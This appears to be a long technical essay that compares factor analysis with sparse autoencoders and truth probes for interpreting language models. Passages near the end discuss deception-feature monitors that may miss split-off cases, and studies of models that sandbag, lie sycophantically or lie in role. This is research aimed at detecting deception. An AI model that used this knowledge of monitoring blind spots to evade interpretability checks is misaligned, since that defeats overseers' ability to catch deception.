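An SAE usually has more features than the activation has coordinates, so the same activation can have several exact descriptions, whereas a fixed set of rotated axes gives only one. For example, if three feature directions in a plane are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.71, 0.71), the activation (2, 1) equals both 2a + b and a + 1.41c, apart from rounding. Both descriptions use two features, so the limit k = 2 in a TopK SAE does not determine which one to use.

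The spark of a dictionary tells us when this can happen. It is the size of the smallest set of feature directions that are linearly dependent:

spark(D) = min { ‖z‖₀ : Dz = 0, z ≠ 0 },

where ‖z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of z. If spark(D) > 2k, then no activation has two different descriptions with at most k active features. To see why, suppose that Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. That is too few for a dependence, so z and z′ must be equal. The three directions above have spark 3, because any two are independent but a + b − 1.41c = 0. Descriptions with one active feature are therefore unique (3 > 2), and descriptions with two need not be (3 < 4).

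So far we have assumed that the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn it too. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the same condition is enough to identify the dictionary, given enough varied samples. If a dictionary with spark above 2k generated the data exactly, with at most k features active in each sample, then any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with k active features must be the same except for the order and scale of its features. This result is stronger than the ones factor analysts have for correlations alone.

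The theorem assumes too many samples to be practical for large dictionaries. For a dictionary of m features, it assumes k + 1 random samples from every possible combination of k active features. That is 2,240 samples for 16 features with three active, but more than 10¹⁸⁰ for 16,384 features with 64 active, an ordinary size for an SAE. Researchers train SAEs of that size on about a billion tokens. Fewer samples may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

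Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that TopK SAEs can meet the conditions. A TopK SAE has exactly k active features by design, and training pushes its reconstruction error towards zero. They prove that the spark condition holds if the encoder always recovers the feature activations that the decoder used to build an activation. However, these are properties of a perfectly trained SAE. Real SAEs have some reconstruction error, and checking the spark of a large dictionary is computationally infeasible.

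*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives three further reasons why trained SAEs fall short. First, because feature activations can't be negative, dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, and an exactly opposite pair would reduce the spark to 2. Second, features that are active together may be nearly dependent, so one set can replace another with only a small reconstruction error. Third, the usual encoder, one matrix multiplication followed by a cutoff, is often too simple to find the best sparse description even when only one exists. The paper also proves that for some dictionaries, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features, so two SAEs with identical feature directions could still activate different features on the same sentence.

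### Changing only the seed

A direct test is to train the same SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) gave each run the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Because an SAE's features come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose matched them across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it was matched to the same feature both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

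By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Two SAEs with 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of one SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated it. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to something else, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10.

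Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but few features were near that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, the second group shrank but levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

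It is tempting to conclude that SAEs are much more reproducible than Paulo and Belrose thought. But the two headline figures measure different things.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
| Features per SAE | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| What counts as a match | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | Any feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 |
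| Result | 30% of features shared by two runs | Features reappear in 75% of other runs on average |

The matching rule alone can make a large difference. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that one set of SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits scores 48% when a feature needs only a similar decoder direction in the other run, and under 2% by Paulo and Belrose's rule. The stricter rule also requires the encoders to agree and pairs features one-to-one. The pairing does not explain the gap, since both Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found that it hardly changed their results. The larger dictionary probably also lowers the Llama figure, given the trend on Pythia-160M, but nobody has separated the effects of dictionary size, model and matching rule for these two figures.

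### Stable subspaces with arbitrary axes

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that, although individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, the subspace they spanned in one run fitted the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as their own. This is the rotation problem again, because the runs recover roughly the same subspace but different axes within it.

They reproduced the effect with artificial data. Their dictionary had 100 features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The spark condition predicts this failure, because uniqueness with eight active features requires a spark greater than 16. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary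 is at most 3.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than this example suggests. The unstable features there have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole activation space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A subspace that large would capture more than half the variance of random directions, so some agreement between runs is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues present basis ambiguity as one mechanism for instability and don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

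Still, the unstable features seem to matter less to the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off stable features, the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions became much worse. Switching off four times as many unstable features, to allow for their being active less often, did little harm. Many of the unstable features seem to be spelling patterns. In explanations written by a language model, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of the unstable features and 32% of the stable ones.

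That is reassuring about the dictionary as a whole but less so about any particular concept. Reconstruction error and prediction loss are averages over ordinary text, in which a feature for something like deliberate deception might hardly ever be active. Song and colleagues found that rare features, which may be the ones a safety researcher is looking for, are the least reproducible. In their SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched pairs of the rarest features had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common.

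### Should consistency be a standard?

Song and colleagues want researchers to report how well features agree across runs, alongside the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity. Their main reason is that people put a lot of work into naming features, and they have to redo it if the next training run produces different ones. Steering a model with a feature, or deleting a feature to make the model forget something, also assumes that the feature is well-defined, which good reconstruction does not show. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the training data for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens the share was 29%.

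Song and colleagues report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M to show that the standard is achievable. The score is the average cosine similarity of paired features, not the share of features that match, so it doesn't contradict the 30% or the 42%. It is also close to a best case, because they chose the training settings that gave the highest score.

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than SAEs with an L1 penalty, but Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The disagreement may be partly because Song and colleagues average over the whole dictionary. Their L1 SAEs had many features that were almost never active, and these pulled the average down. In the GPT-2 experiments, almost all of the L1 features were stable, but the L1 SAE explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. A standard for consistency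 would therefore have to fix the measure and the level of reconstruction before anyone could use it to rank methods.

Consistency between runs is also only indirect evidence that the features are right. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial data sets, there were 80 real features and the SAE had room for 160. Each run matched the real features at 0.95, but the runs matched each other at only 0.77 because they used the spare features differently. Runs can also agree on the wrong answer, as repeated runs of varimax did on Thurstone's boxes. Training more SAEs will not reveal a bias against nested concepts if they all share it.

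### Attempts to make SAEs identifiable

Nelson and colleagues tried to remove the three obstacles they had identified. They allowed negative feature activations, so that one feature can cover a direction and its opposite. They added a penalty that discourages overlap between features likely to be active together, and they replaced the encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. They proved that two such SAEs will have nearly the same directions and active features if the reconstruction error is small, the active features are nearly at right angles to each other, and the data contain enough different combinations of features.

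The table shows how well their SAEs agreed across seeds as they added each change. "Directions" is the average cosine similarity of paired features. "Active features" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active features | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
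| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty too | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder too | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data the full method is almost perfect. On a real language model it is slightly worse than an ordinary TopK SAE, and just allowing negative values works best. Nelson and colleagues attribute the weaker result mostly to the difficulty of training. Another possible reason is that real activations are not exact sums of a few fixed directions, whereas the artificial ones were constructed that way. The first row also confirms their warning about directions. Ordinary TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M learn fairly similar directions but differ much more in which features are active on a given input, which is what someone monitoring a concept would want to know.

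*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) instead imposes an order on the features. During training, the SAE often has to rebuild the activation from only the first few features in its list, so the most useful ones move to the front, much as principal components are ordered by variance. On Gemma-2-2B, different runs ordered their features similarly, and the first thousand or so features were more stable than in comparable SAEs. The remaining features, and the dictionary on average, were less stable.

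Jedryszek and Crook make the simplest proposal, which is to add a small penalty on the SAE's weights. On the small model Pythia-70M, this raises the share of live features that pass the strict test from under 2% to about 35%, but it also kills about 90% of the features, leaving roughly 1,700 of 16,384. The number of shared features therefore rises from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with a smaller dictionary would do much the same, but they did not test this. They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%. However, they steered only with features that had a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 they sampled from the new SAE had none. Counting those as failures lowers the new SAE's rate to 8.0%.

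Gerasimov and colleagues leave the objective unchanged. They pool the features from many runs, remove duplicates, build a new SAE from the features that reappear most often, and train it briefly. The new SAE is more stable and reconstructs activations about as well as before. A careful psychologist might similarly keep the factors that replicate across several samples of people. Both methods require running the study many times.

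### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose draw a different conclusion from this disagreement. They suggest treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than as a complete list of what the model uses. A set of features can be useful even if other sets are equally valid.

Results from Ghosh and colleagues support this view. They tested how well a single SAE feature could pick out a concept chosen in advance. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens did about as well as those trained on 500 million, even though the features had mostly not converged. Song and colleagues reply that a useful decomposition is more useful if it is stable, which is true but does not settle how much stability a given purpose needs.

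Someone who wants a feature for detecting or steering one behaviour can test it on new data, and it matters little whether another seed would have produced it. The seed matters more for claims about everything a model represents. Some researchers have hoped to use a full list of features to verify that a model will never lie, which makes the absence of a feature as important as its presence. But if one dictionary has no feature for deception, another seed might still produce one, since even across nine runs, about a third of the features in each SAE appeared in none of the others.

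## How many factors or features to keep

The features that an SAE finds also depend on how many the researcher gives it room for. Factor analysts face a similar choice, and most of their rules for it start from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix R. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies

Rv = λv.

If v has length one, λ is the variance of the weighted sum of test scores with weights v. The eigenvectors are therefore the weights of the principal components, and the eigenvalues are the components' variances. With p tests, the p eigenvalues add up to p because each standardised test has variance one. The simplified version of the four tests has eigenvalues 1.64, 1.64, 0.36 and 0.36, which suggests two factors.

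### From a fixed cutoff to parallel analysis

The simplest rule is to keep as many factors as the correlation matrix has eigenvalues above 1, since a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single test. Louis Guttman proved in 1954 that if the factor model holds exactly, the number of eigenvalues above 1 in the population's correlation matrix is a lower bound on the number of factors. Kaiser, who also devised varimax, made this cutoff a working rule in 1960.

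The trouble is that researchers have samples, not populations. Suppose that 10 tests are completely unrelated. In the population every eigenvalue is exactly 1, so there is nothing to keep. In a sample, some tests correlate by chance, and the first principal component is the combination that benefits most from these accidents. For large tables of pure noise, with p variables and n observations, the largest eigenvalue is close to

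(1 + √(p/n))²,

as Dobriban and Owen (2017) explain in *Deterministic parallel analysis*. With 100 people this gives (1 + √0.1)², or about 1.7, although in samples this small the true figure is usually a little lower. Four or five of the ten eigenvalues will be above 1, so the rule finds four or five factors where there are none. Even with 1,000 people, the largest noise eigenvalue is about 1.2.

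Raymond Cattell introduced the scree plot in 1966. The researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keeps the factors before the last large drop. This often works, but there is no fixed cutoff, so two people can see the drop in different places on the same plot.

John Horn's parallel analysis, published in 1965, compares the eigenvalues with what chance alone would produce. The most common version today works as follows:

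1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real data.
2. Shuffle each test's scores among the people, separately for each test. Ann might now have Ben's vocabulary score and Cora's reading score, so any remaining correlations are due to chance.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Keep the first factor if the largest real eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the largest shuffled ones. Then compare the second with the second, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

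*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives an example using AI models' scores on six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, so Kaiser's rule would keep a second factor. Parallel analysis would drop it because the 95th percentile for shuffled scores was higher, at 1.92.

In simulations where the number of factors is known, parallel analysis has been one of the most accurate methods. But a very strong factor, such as overall ability, can make it miss weaker ones, a problem Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Shuffling a test's scores doesn't change their variance, so the part that comes from the strong factor is counted as noise and raises the threshold for weaker factors. Dobriban and Owen therefore subtract each factor they accept before testing for the next. Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, shows that noise with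 many extreme values also raises the threshold, and proposes replacing each score with its rank.

Shadowing may explain why parallel analysis in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found five factors in raw benchmark scores but six after a processing step reduced the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34.

Keeping the wrong number of factors changes the factors themselves. Suppose a psychologist keeps only one factor for the simplified four tests, with loadings a₁ to a₄. To reproduce the two correlations of 0.64, the loadings must satisfy a₁a₂ = a₃a₄ = 0.64. But then the product of a₁a₃ and a₂a₄, two of the predicted correlations between verbal and numerical tests, is about 0.41, so neither can be zero, although the actual correlations are. If the psychologist keeps three factors, the third has only chance correlations to explain, and rotation can move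 part of a real factor's loadings onto it.

### Tom Swift's metal boxes

In *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong (1967) invented an analyst called Tom Swift, who has to classify 63 metal boxes and knows nothing about geometry or metals. Swift takes 11 measurements of each box. Five are thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound, and the other six, such as volume, weight and surface area, are combinations of those five. Swift runs PCA, keeps the components with eigenvalues above 1, rotates them while keeping them at right angles to each other, and interprets only loadings above 0.70.

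He gets three components, which account for 90.7% of the variance. The first has high loadings for thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight and edge length, and he names it "compactness" for lack of a better word. He calls the other two "intensity" (density and cost) and "shortness" (length, diagonal and cross-section). When he adds nine more properties, such as hardness and melting point, he gets five components with even stranger names. Armstrong concluded that explaining 90% of the variance doesn't show that the factors are the right ones, and that someone without a prior theory can't judge the result.

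Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, reply that Swift's methods were at fault. His combination of PCA, the eigenvalue rule and varimax was so common that its users called it "Little Jiffy", but it was a bad match for these boxes. Armstrong made every box at least as long as it was wide and at least as wide as it was thick, so the dimensions were correlated (0.60 for thickness and width), but varimax keeps factors uncorrelated. Many of the measurements are also products of the dimensions, whereas the factor model allows only weighted sums. Finally, a common factor must affect at least two measurements, and only one depended on cost.

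Armstrong's data were no longer available, so Preacher and MacCallum used a correlation matrix that Ledyard Tucker had generated by the same method. Its first five eigenvalues are 6.87, 1.98, 1.10, 0.53 and 0.31, so Kaiser's rule again keeps three factors. For the scree plot and parallel analysis, they replaced the 1s on the matrix's diagonal with estimates of the variance each measurement shares with the others. The fourth and fifth eigenvalues were then 0.52 and 0.09, and both methods indicated four factors. They rotated the factors and allowed them to correlate, which makes loadings above 1 possible. Thickness, width and length each loaded above 1 on a separate factor and at most 0.12 in absolute value on the others.

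| Analysis | Number kept | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Swift, 11 measurements | 3 | Compactness, intensity, shortness |
| Swift, 11 measurements, ignoring the eigenvalue rule | 4 | Thickness, intensity, length, width |
| Swift, 20 measurements | 5 | Impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference, length |
| Reanalysis, 11 measurements | 4 | Thickness, width, length, density/cost |

The second row shows that the eigenvalue rule was the main problem. When Armstrong himself tried four components, PCA with varimax found the three dimensions well enough. Although the rule keeps too many factors in pure noise, it kept too few here.

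The reanalysis still did not separate density from cost. Preacher and MacCallum argue that it couldn't have, given so few measurements of either, and that five was the wrong number of factors to expect. That seems right, but it also supports part of Armstrong's case, because the number of common factors depends on what the researcher measured as well as on the boxes. The "density/cost" factor is also the same one Swift called "intensity", though the new name is more careful.

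Preacher and MacCallum also found that the default choices caused problems on real data, 24 ability tests taken by 145 schoolchildren. The fifth eigenvalue was 1.014, so Kaiser's rule kept a fifth component, which mixed memory tests with spatial ones. The scree plot and parallel analysis both gave four factors, and these were easier to interpret.

### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

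The researcher sets the number of features in an SAE before training. A larger SAE trained on the same activations often has several narrower features in place of one, a pattern called feature splitting. For example, a feature for base64 text (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters) became three in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness by copying features from a 1,536-feature SAE into one with 768, both trained on GPT-2. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction,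 so it had been missing information. Reconstruction tended to get worse when the copied features closely resembled existing ones, because they duplicated information.

That is an argument for larger dictionaries only if their features are also atomic, and the sparsity penalty works against atomic features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The second SAE is sparser and reconstructs the activations equally well, but it has no feature for blue.

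To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, which they call a "meta-SAE", on the feature directions of another SAE. The review draft of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports that they broke down 49,152 features into combinations of 2,304 meta-features, with about four in each combination. A feature for Albert Einstein became a sum of meta-features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

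This is good evidence that many features in large SAEs are combinations. It is weaker evidence that the meta-features are the real units, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The researchers also chose the number of meta-features, and a meta-SAE with a different number might have split the Einstein feature differently.

### Parallel analysis on activations

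We can't use parallel analysis to choose the size of an SAE. A correlation matrix has only as many eigenvalues as the activation has coordinates, and an SAE usually has many more features than that. At most, we could use parallel analysis to decide how many principal components to keep.

Even for that, the usual version of parallel analysis has problems. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that it finds the factors that stand clearly above the noise, but his theorem assumes independent observations, and neighbouring tokens in a document are far from independent. In an extreme case, there are 1,000 coordinates and 1,000 documents of 100 tokens each, all the tokens in a document have the same activation, and the coordinates are unrelated. There are then only 1,000 independent observations, so the largest noise eigenvalue is about (1 + √1)² = 4. Shuffling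 each coordinate separately across the 100,000 tokens makes the tokens nearly independent and gives a threshold of about (1 + √0.01)² = 1.21. Parallel analysis would therefore accept many components that are pure noise.

Some coordinates and some tokens also have far larger values than others. In *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020) give an example with one real component and noise whose size varies across the table. Shuffling spreads the large values evenly down each column, which lowers the threshold, so parallel analysis picks eleven components. They instead leave every number in place and randomly flip its sign, which breaks up the correlations but preserves the uneven sizes. They also adapt the method to noise that is dependent within blocks.

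A suitable version for activations might subtract each coordinate's mean and then flip its sign for all the tokens of a document at once. This would preserve the similarity between neighbouring tokens, and in the extreme case above it would give the correct threshold of about 4. Hong and colleagues tested their method on simulations and astronomical data, so whether it works on activations is an open question.

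Even with a better null, parallel analysis would only rule out components that could arise by chance, and researchers can collect so many tokens that chance is no longer the main worry. With 4,096 coordinates and 100 million independent tokens, the noise threshold is 1.013, almost the same as Kaiser's cutoff of 1. A component can be far above the threshold and still reflect only punctuation or a token's position in the text.

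So the null hypothesis should be more specific than "the coordinates are unrelated". *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of how well 12 language models play 50 strategic games, is a useful example. It estimates the noise in the models' measured strengths and uses it to simulate data with no common factor and data with exactly one. In the real data, the first factor explained 38% of the variance, above the 95th percentile of 33% for data with no factor. The second explained 16%, below the 18% for data with exactly one factor, so the study found no good evidence for a second factor.

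Activations have practically no measurement error, so a researcher would have to decide what counts as noise. One candidate is the variation between paraphrases of the same statement. The test would then show how many dimensions vary more between different statements than between paraphrases.

### The shortest description

Another approach is to choose the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending someone the feature activations for each token, from which a decoder rebuilds the original activation to a fixed accuracy. If L features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each value takes B bits, the message needs at most about

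L(B + log₂ D)

bits, because the sender must also say which features are active. The decoder adds a one-off cost that matters little with enough data.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features, 65 active features per token and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 coordinates directly takes 5,376 bits but avoids the SAE's reconstruction error. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, which needs only one active feature but about 2,000 bits to name it. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies by the 7 bits per value where its formula adds them.) Doubling the SAE's dictionary would add one bit per active feature, so it would shorten the description only if the same accuracy then took 62 active features or fewer.

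Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. Features that looked like pen strokes gave the shortest description. The features looked like whole digits in wider, sparser SAEs and like small fragments in narrower ones.

Description length also gives a rule for when to split features. Suppose features A and B are each present half the time. If they are independent, recording them separately takes 2 bits, while using three features ("A only", "B only" and "both") takes 2.4. If A and B always occur together, one combined feature takes 1 bit, so combining them is better. Sparsity alone would favour the combined feature in both cases.

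But the rule doesn't lead to separate colours and shapes here. If all nine combinations are equally common, recording whether each of the six simple features is present takes 5.5 bits per object, while recording the nine combined features takes 4.5. A code that uses the fact that every object has exactly one colour and one shape needs 3.2 bits either way. The shortest description therefore depends on the code as well as the data, and it may not use the features a person would choose.

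### Factor analysis one region at a time

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, return to factor analysis itself but give up on a single set of factors for the whole activation space. They use a mixture of factor analyzers, which divides the space into regions and fits a small factor model in each. In region k,

h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε,

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are its loadings and z holds the factor scores. One region in Llama 3.1 8B covers film and book genres, and its factors separate fantasy, television and detective stories. Because the factors in a region can rotate freely, Shafran and colleagues mostly interpret the subspace they span.

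They trained models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations each, and gave every region ten factors as a practical compromise. This approach therefore requires choosing both the number of regions and the number of factors in each. Regions became narrower as their number increased, much as larger SAEs have narrower features. In Gemma-2-2B most regions came to centre on particular words, while in Llama most still covered broad themes even with 32,000 regions.

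Steering towards the region centres worked better than steering with SAE features in most settings, and on Gemma the median score was about twice as high. Using more regions brought no consistent improvement. The local factors mattered for some tasks but not others. When Shafran and colleagues used only the centres to locate the information Gemma relies on, accuracy stayed about the same for a city's continent, country and language, but fell from 80% to 39% for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. A researcher who had tested only the geography tasks might have concluded that the ten factors per region were unnecessary.

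### Is there a true number?

Armstrong built his boxes from five properties, yet the measurements supported only four common factors. Nobody built a language model from a list of features, so there is no known number to check against. A model may still have a definite number of features, but the evidence from SAEs doesn't point to one. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that some newer SAEs learn to reconstruct activations at several widths, so researchers don't have to choose a single size.

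In ordinary factor analysis, the number of factors to keep depends on the purpose. Dobriban and Owen point out that the best number for removing noise from data can be much smaller than the true number of factors, while someone looking for new, interpretable factors may want to keep weaker ones.

Some dictionary sizes are still better than others. A dictionary with one feature for deception may differ only in detail from one with separate features for lying, flattery and bluffing. But a dictionary with no feature that responds to bluffing has lost information, and the stitching experiments show that small dictionaries do lose some. In a large dictionary, a monitor that watches a single "deception" feature may miss cases that have split off into other features. A researcher can check for both problems by testing dictionaries of several sizes on many kinds of deception, using groups of features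 as well as single ones.

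## One truth direction or several

A network could have one direction for truth or a different one for each kind of truth, just as an SAE can have one feature for deception or several narrower ones. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about abilities, and their models help to show what we can conclude from the evidence on truth directions.

### General, group and bifactor models

The simplest model is Spearman's, with one general factor. Another model gives each domain, such as verbal or numerical tests, its own group factor, and these factors may correlate. The bifactor model, which Karl Holzinger and Frances Swineford introduced in 1937, has both kinds of factor:

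score in domain d = general part + domain part + remainder,

or, in symbols,

x = aG + bS_d + ε.

G is the general factor, S_d is the factor for domain d, and a and b are the test's loadings. The usual version assumes that G, the domain factors and the remainders are uncorrelated, as *Examining the Structure of Difficulties in Emotion Regulation Scale with Chinese Population* explains. If every test has a = b = 0.6, the correlation between two tests is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 when they come from the same domain and 0.36 when they come from different domains. Averaging nine tests from nine domains shrinks the domain parts, so the average has a correlation of 0.55 with a test from a tenth domain.

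| Model | Measure built in one domain, used in another | Measure built on many domains, used in a new one |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | Works about as well as at home | Works |
| Uncorrelated group factors | No better than chance | No better than chance |
| Correlated group factors | Depends on the pair of domains | Depends on how close the new domain is to the others |
| Bifactor | Works, but less well than at home | Works better than a measure from one domain |

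The last two models can be hard to tell apart. If every pair of group factors correlates at 0.5, we can write each one as 0.71G + 0.71S_d, which gives a bifactor model with the same predictions.

Bifactor models also tend to fit well whether or not the general factor is real. *Investigating the genetic architecture of general and specific psychopathology in adolescence* compares the models on data from 3,650 adolescents. On a fit index where 1 is perfect, a single factor scored 0.835, correlated group factors 0.961 and the bifactor model 0.965. But the bifactor model used 197 parameters, compared with 152 for the correlated group factors, and may have fitted some noise. Small changes to the model can also alter the general factor. In *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, letting the domain factors correlate raised the average loading of one group of symptoms on the general factor from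 0.34 to 0.52.

Psychologists can correlate verbal and numerical ability because the same person can take both tests. A statement belongs to only one domain, so nobody can correlate its truth in geography with its truth in arithmetic, and researchers compare directions instead. If t_d is the difference of means in domain d, the bifactor model becomes t_d = g + s_d, where g is the same in every domain and s_d is specific to domain d.

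### Early truth probes

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe, a small neural network, to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. It worked on subjects it had not seen in training, but Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that such probes failed on statements containing "not".

Burns and colleagues had meanwhile tried to find truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes pairs of statements that can't both be true, such as a question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". It looks for a direction that gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with a small value of

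(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second rules out the evasive answer of 0.5 for both.

Truth satisfies these conditions, but so do many other properties. Suppose a direction gives a high reading to "yes" when a question mentions Paris and to "no" when it doesn't. The two answers always get opposite readings, so the direction minimises the formula without depending on truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains how prominent features of this kind can mislead CCS. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) reports that CCS and PCA make similar predictions even though PCA ignores the consistency condition, so the condition may have little effect.

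Marks and Tegmark made the best early case for a general truth direction. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified statements about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. They also took the mean activation for true statements about cities, subtracted the mean for false ones, and added the difference to the activations for false statements about Spanish words. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements like true ones, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85. But a direction derived from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, though it classified truth poorly. The score of 0.85 is therefore weaker evidence for a truth direction than it seems.

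### Ten domains in one model

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, from February 2026, tests ten domains in Llama 3.3 70B. Five are kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (facts about Frodo or Peter Pan) and ethical. Three come from earlier tests of deception: insider trading, deliberate underperformance and lying while playing a role. The other two are sycophantic lying and expectation-inverted lying. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements count as lies because they violate that request.

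Like most recent work, the study reports AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true (or honest) example above a randomly chosen false (or dishonest) one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards. Every probe scored above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A single probe trained on all ten domains did well on all of them.

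The study concludes that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that probes trained on one domain can miss the general one. However, the success of the joint probe is weak evidence for a general factor. If none of the ten differences of means is a weighted sum of the others, there is always a vector w with

w · t_d = 1 for every d,

even if all ten are at right angles. This is just ten equations in 8,192 unknowns. How well w separates true from false depends on what else varies along it, but a shared direction of some kind is almost guaranteed. The joint probe even fits the expectation-inverted domain, where the labels are the reverse of literal truth.

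Testing probes on a domain left out of training is more informative, because they would score at chance there if truth were represented only by uncorrelated group factors. By that test, the five kinds of truth have something in common, but sycophantic lying has much less in common with them. Probes trained on four of the five kinds scored 0.62 on sycophantic lying. They scored 0.74 in the same model before post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), so post-training seems to have moved the directions apart.

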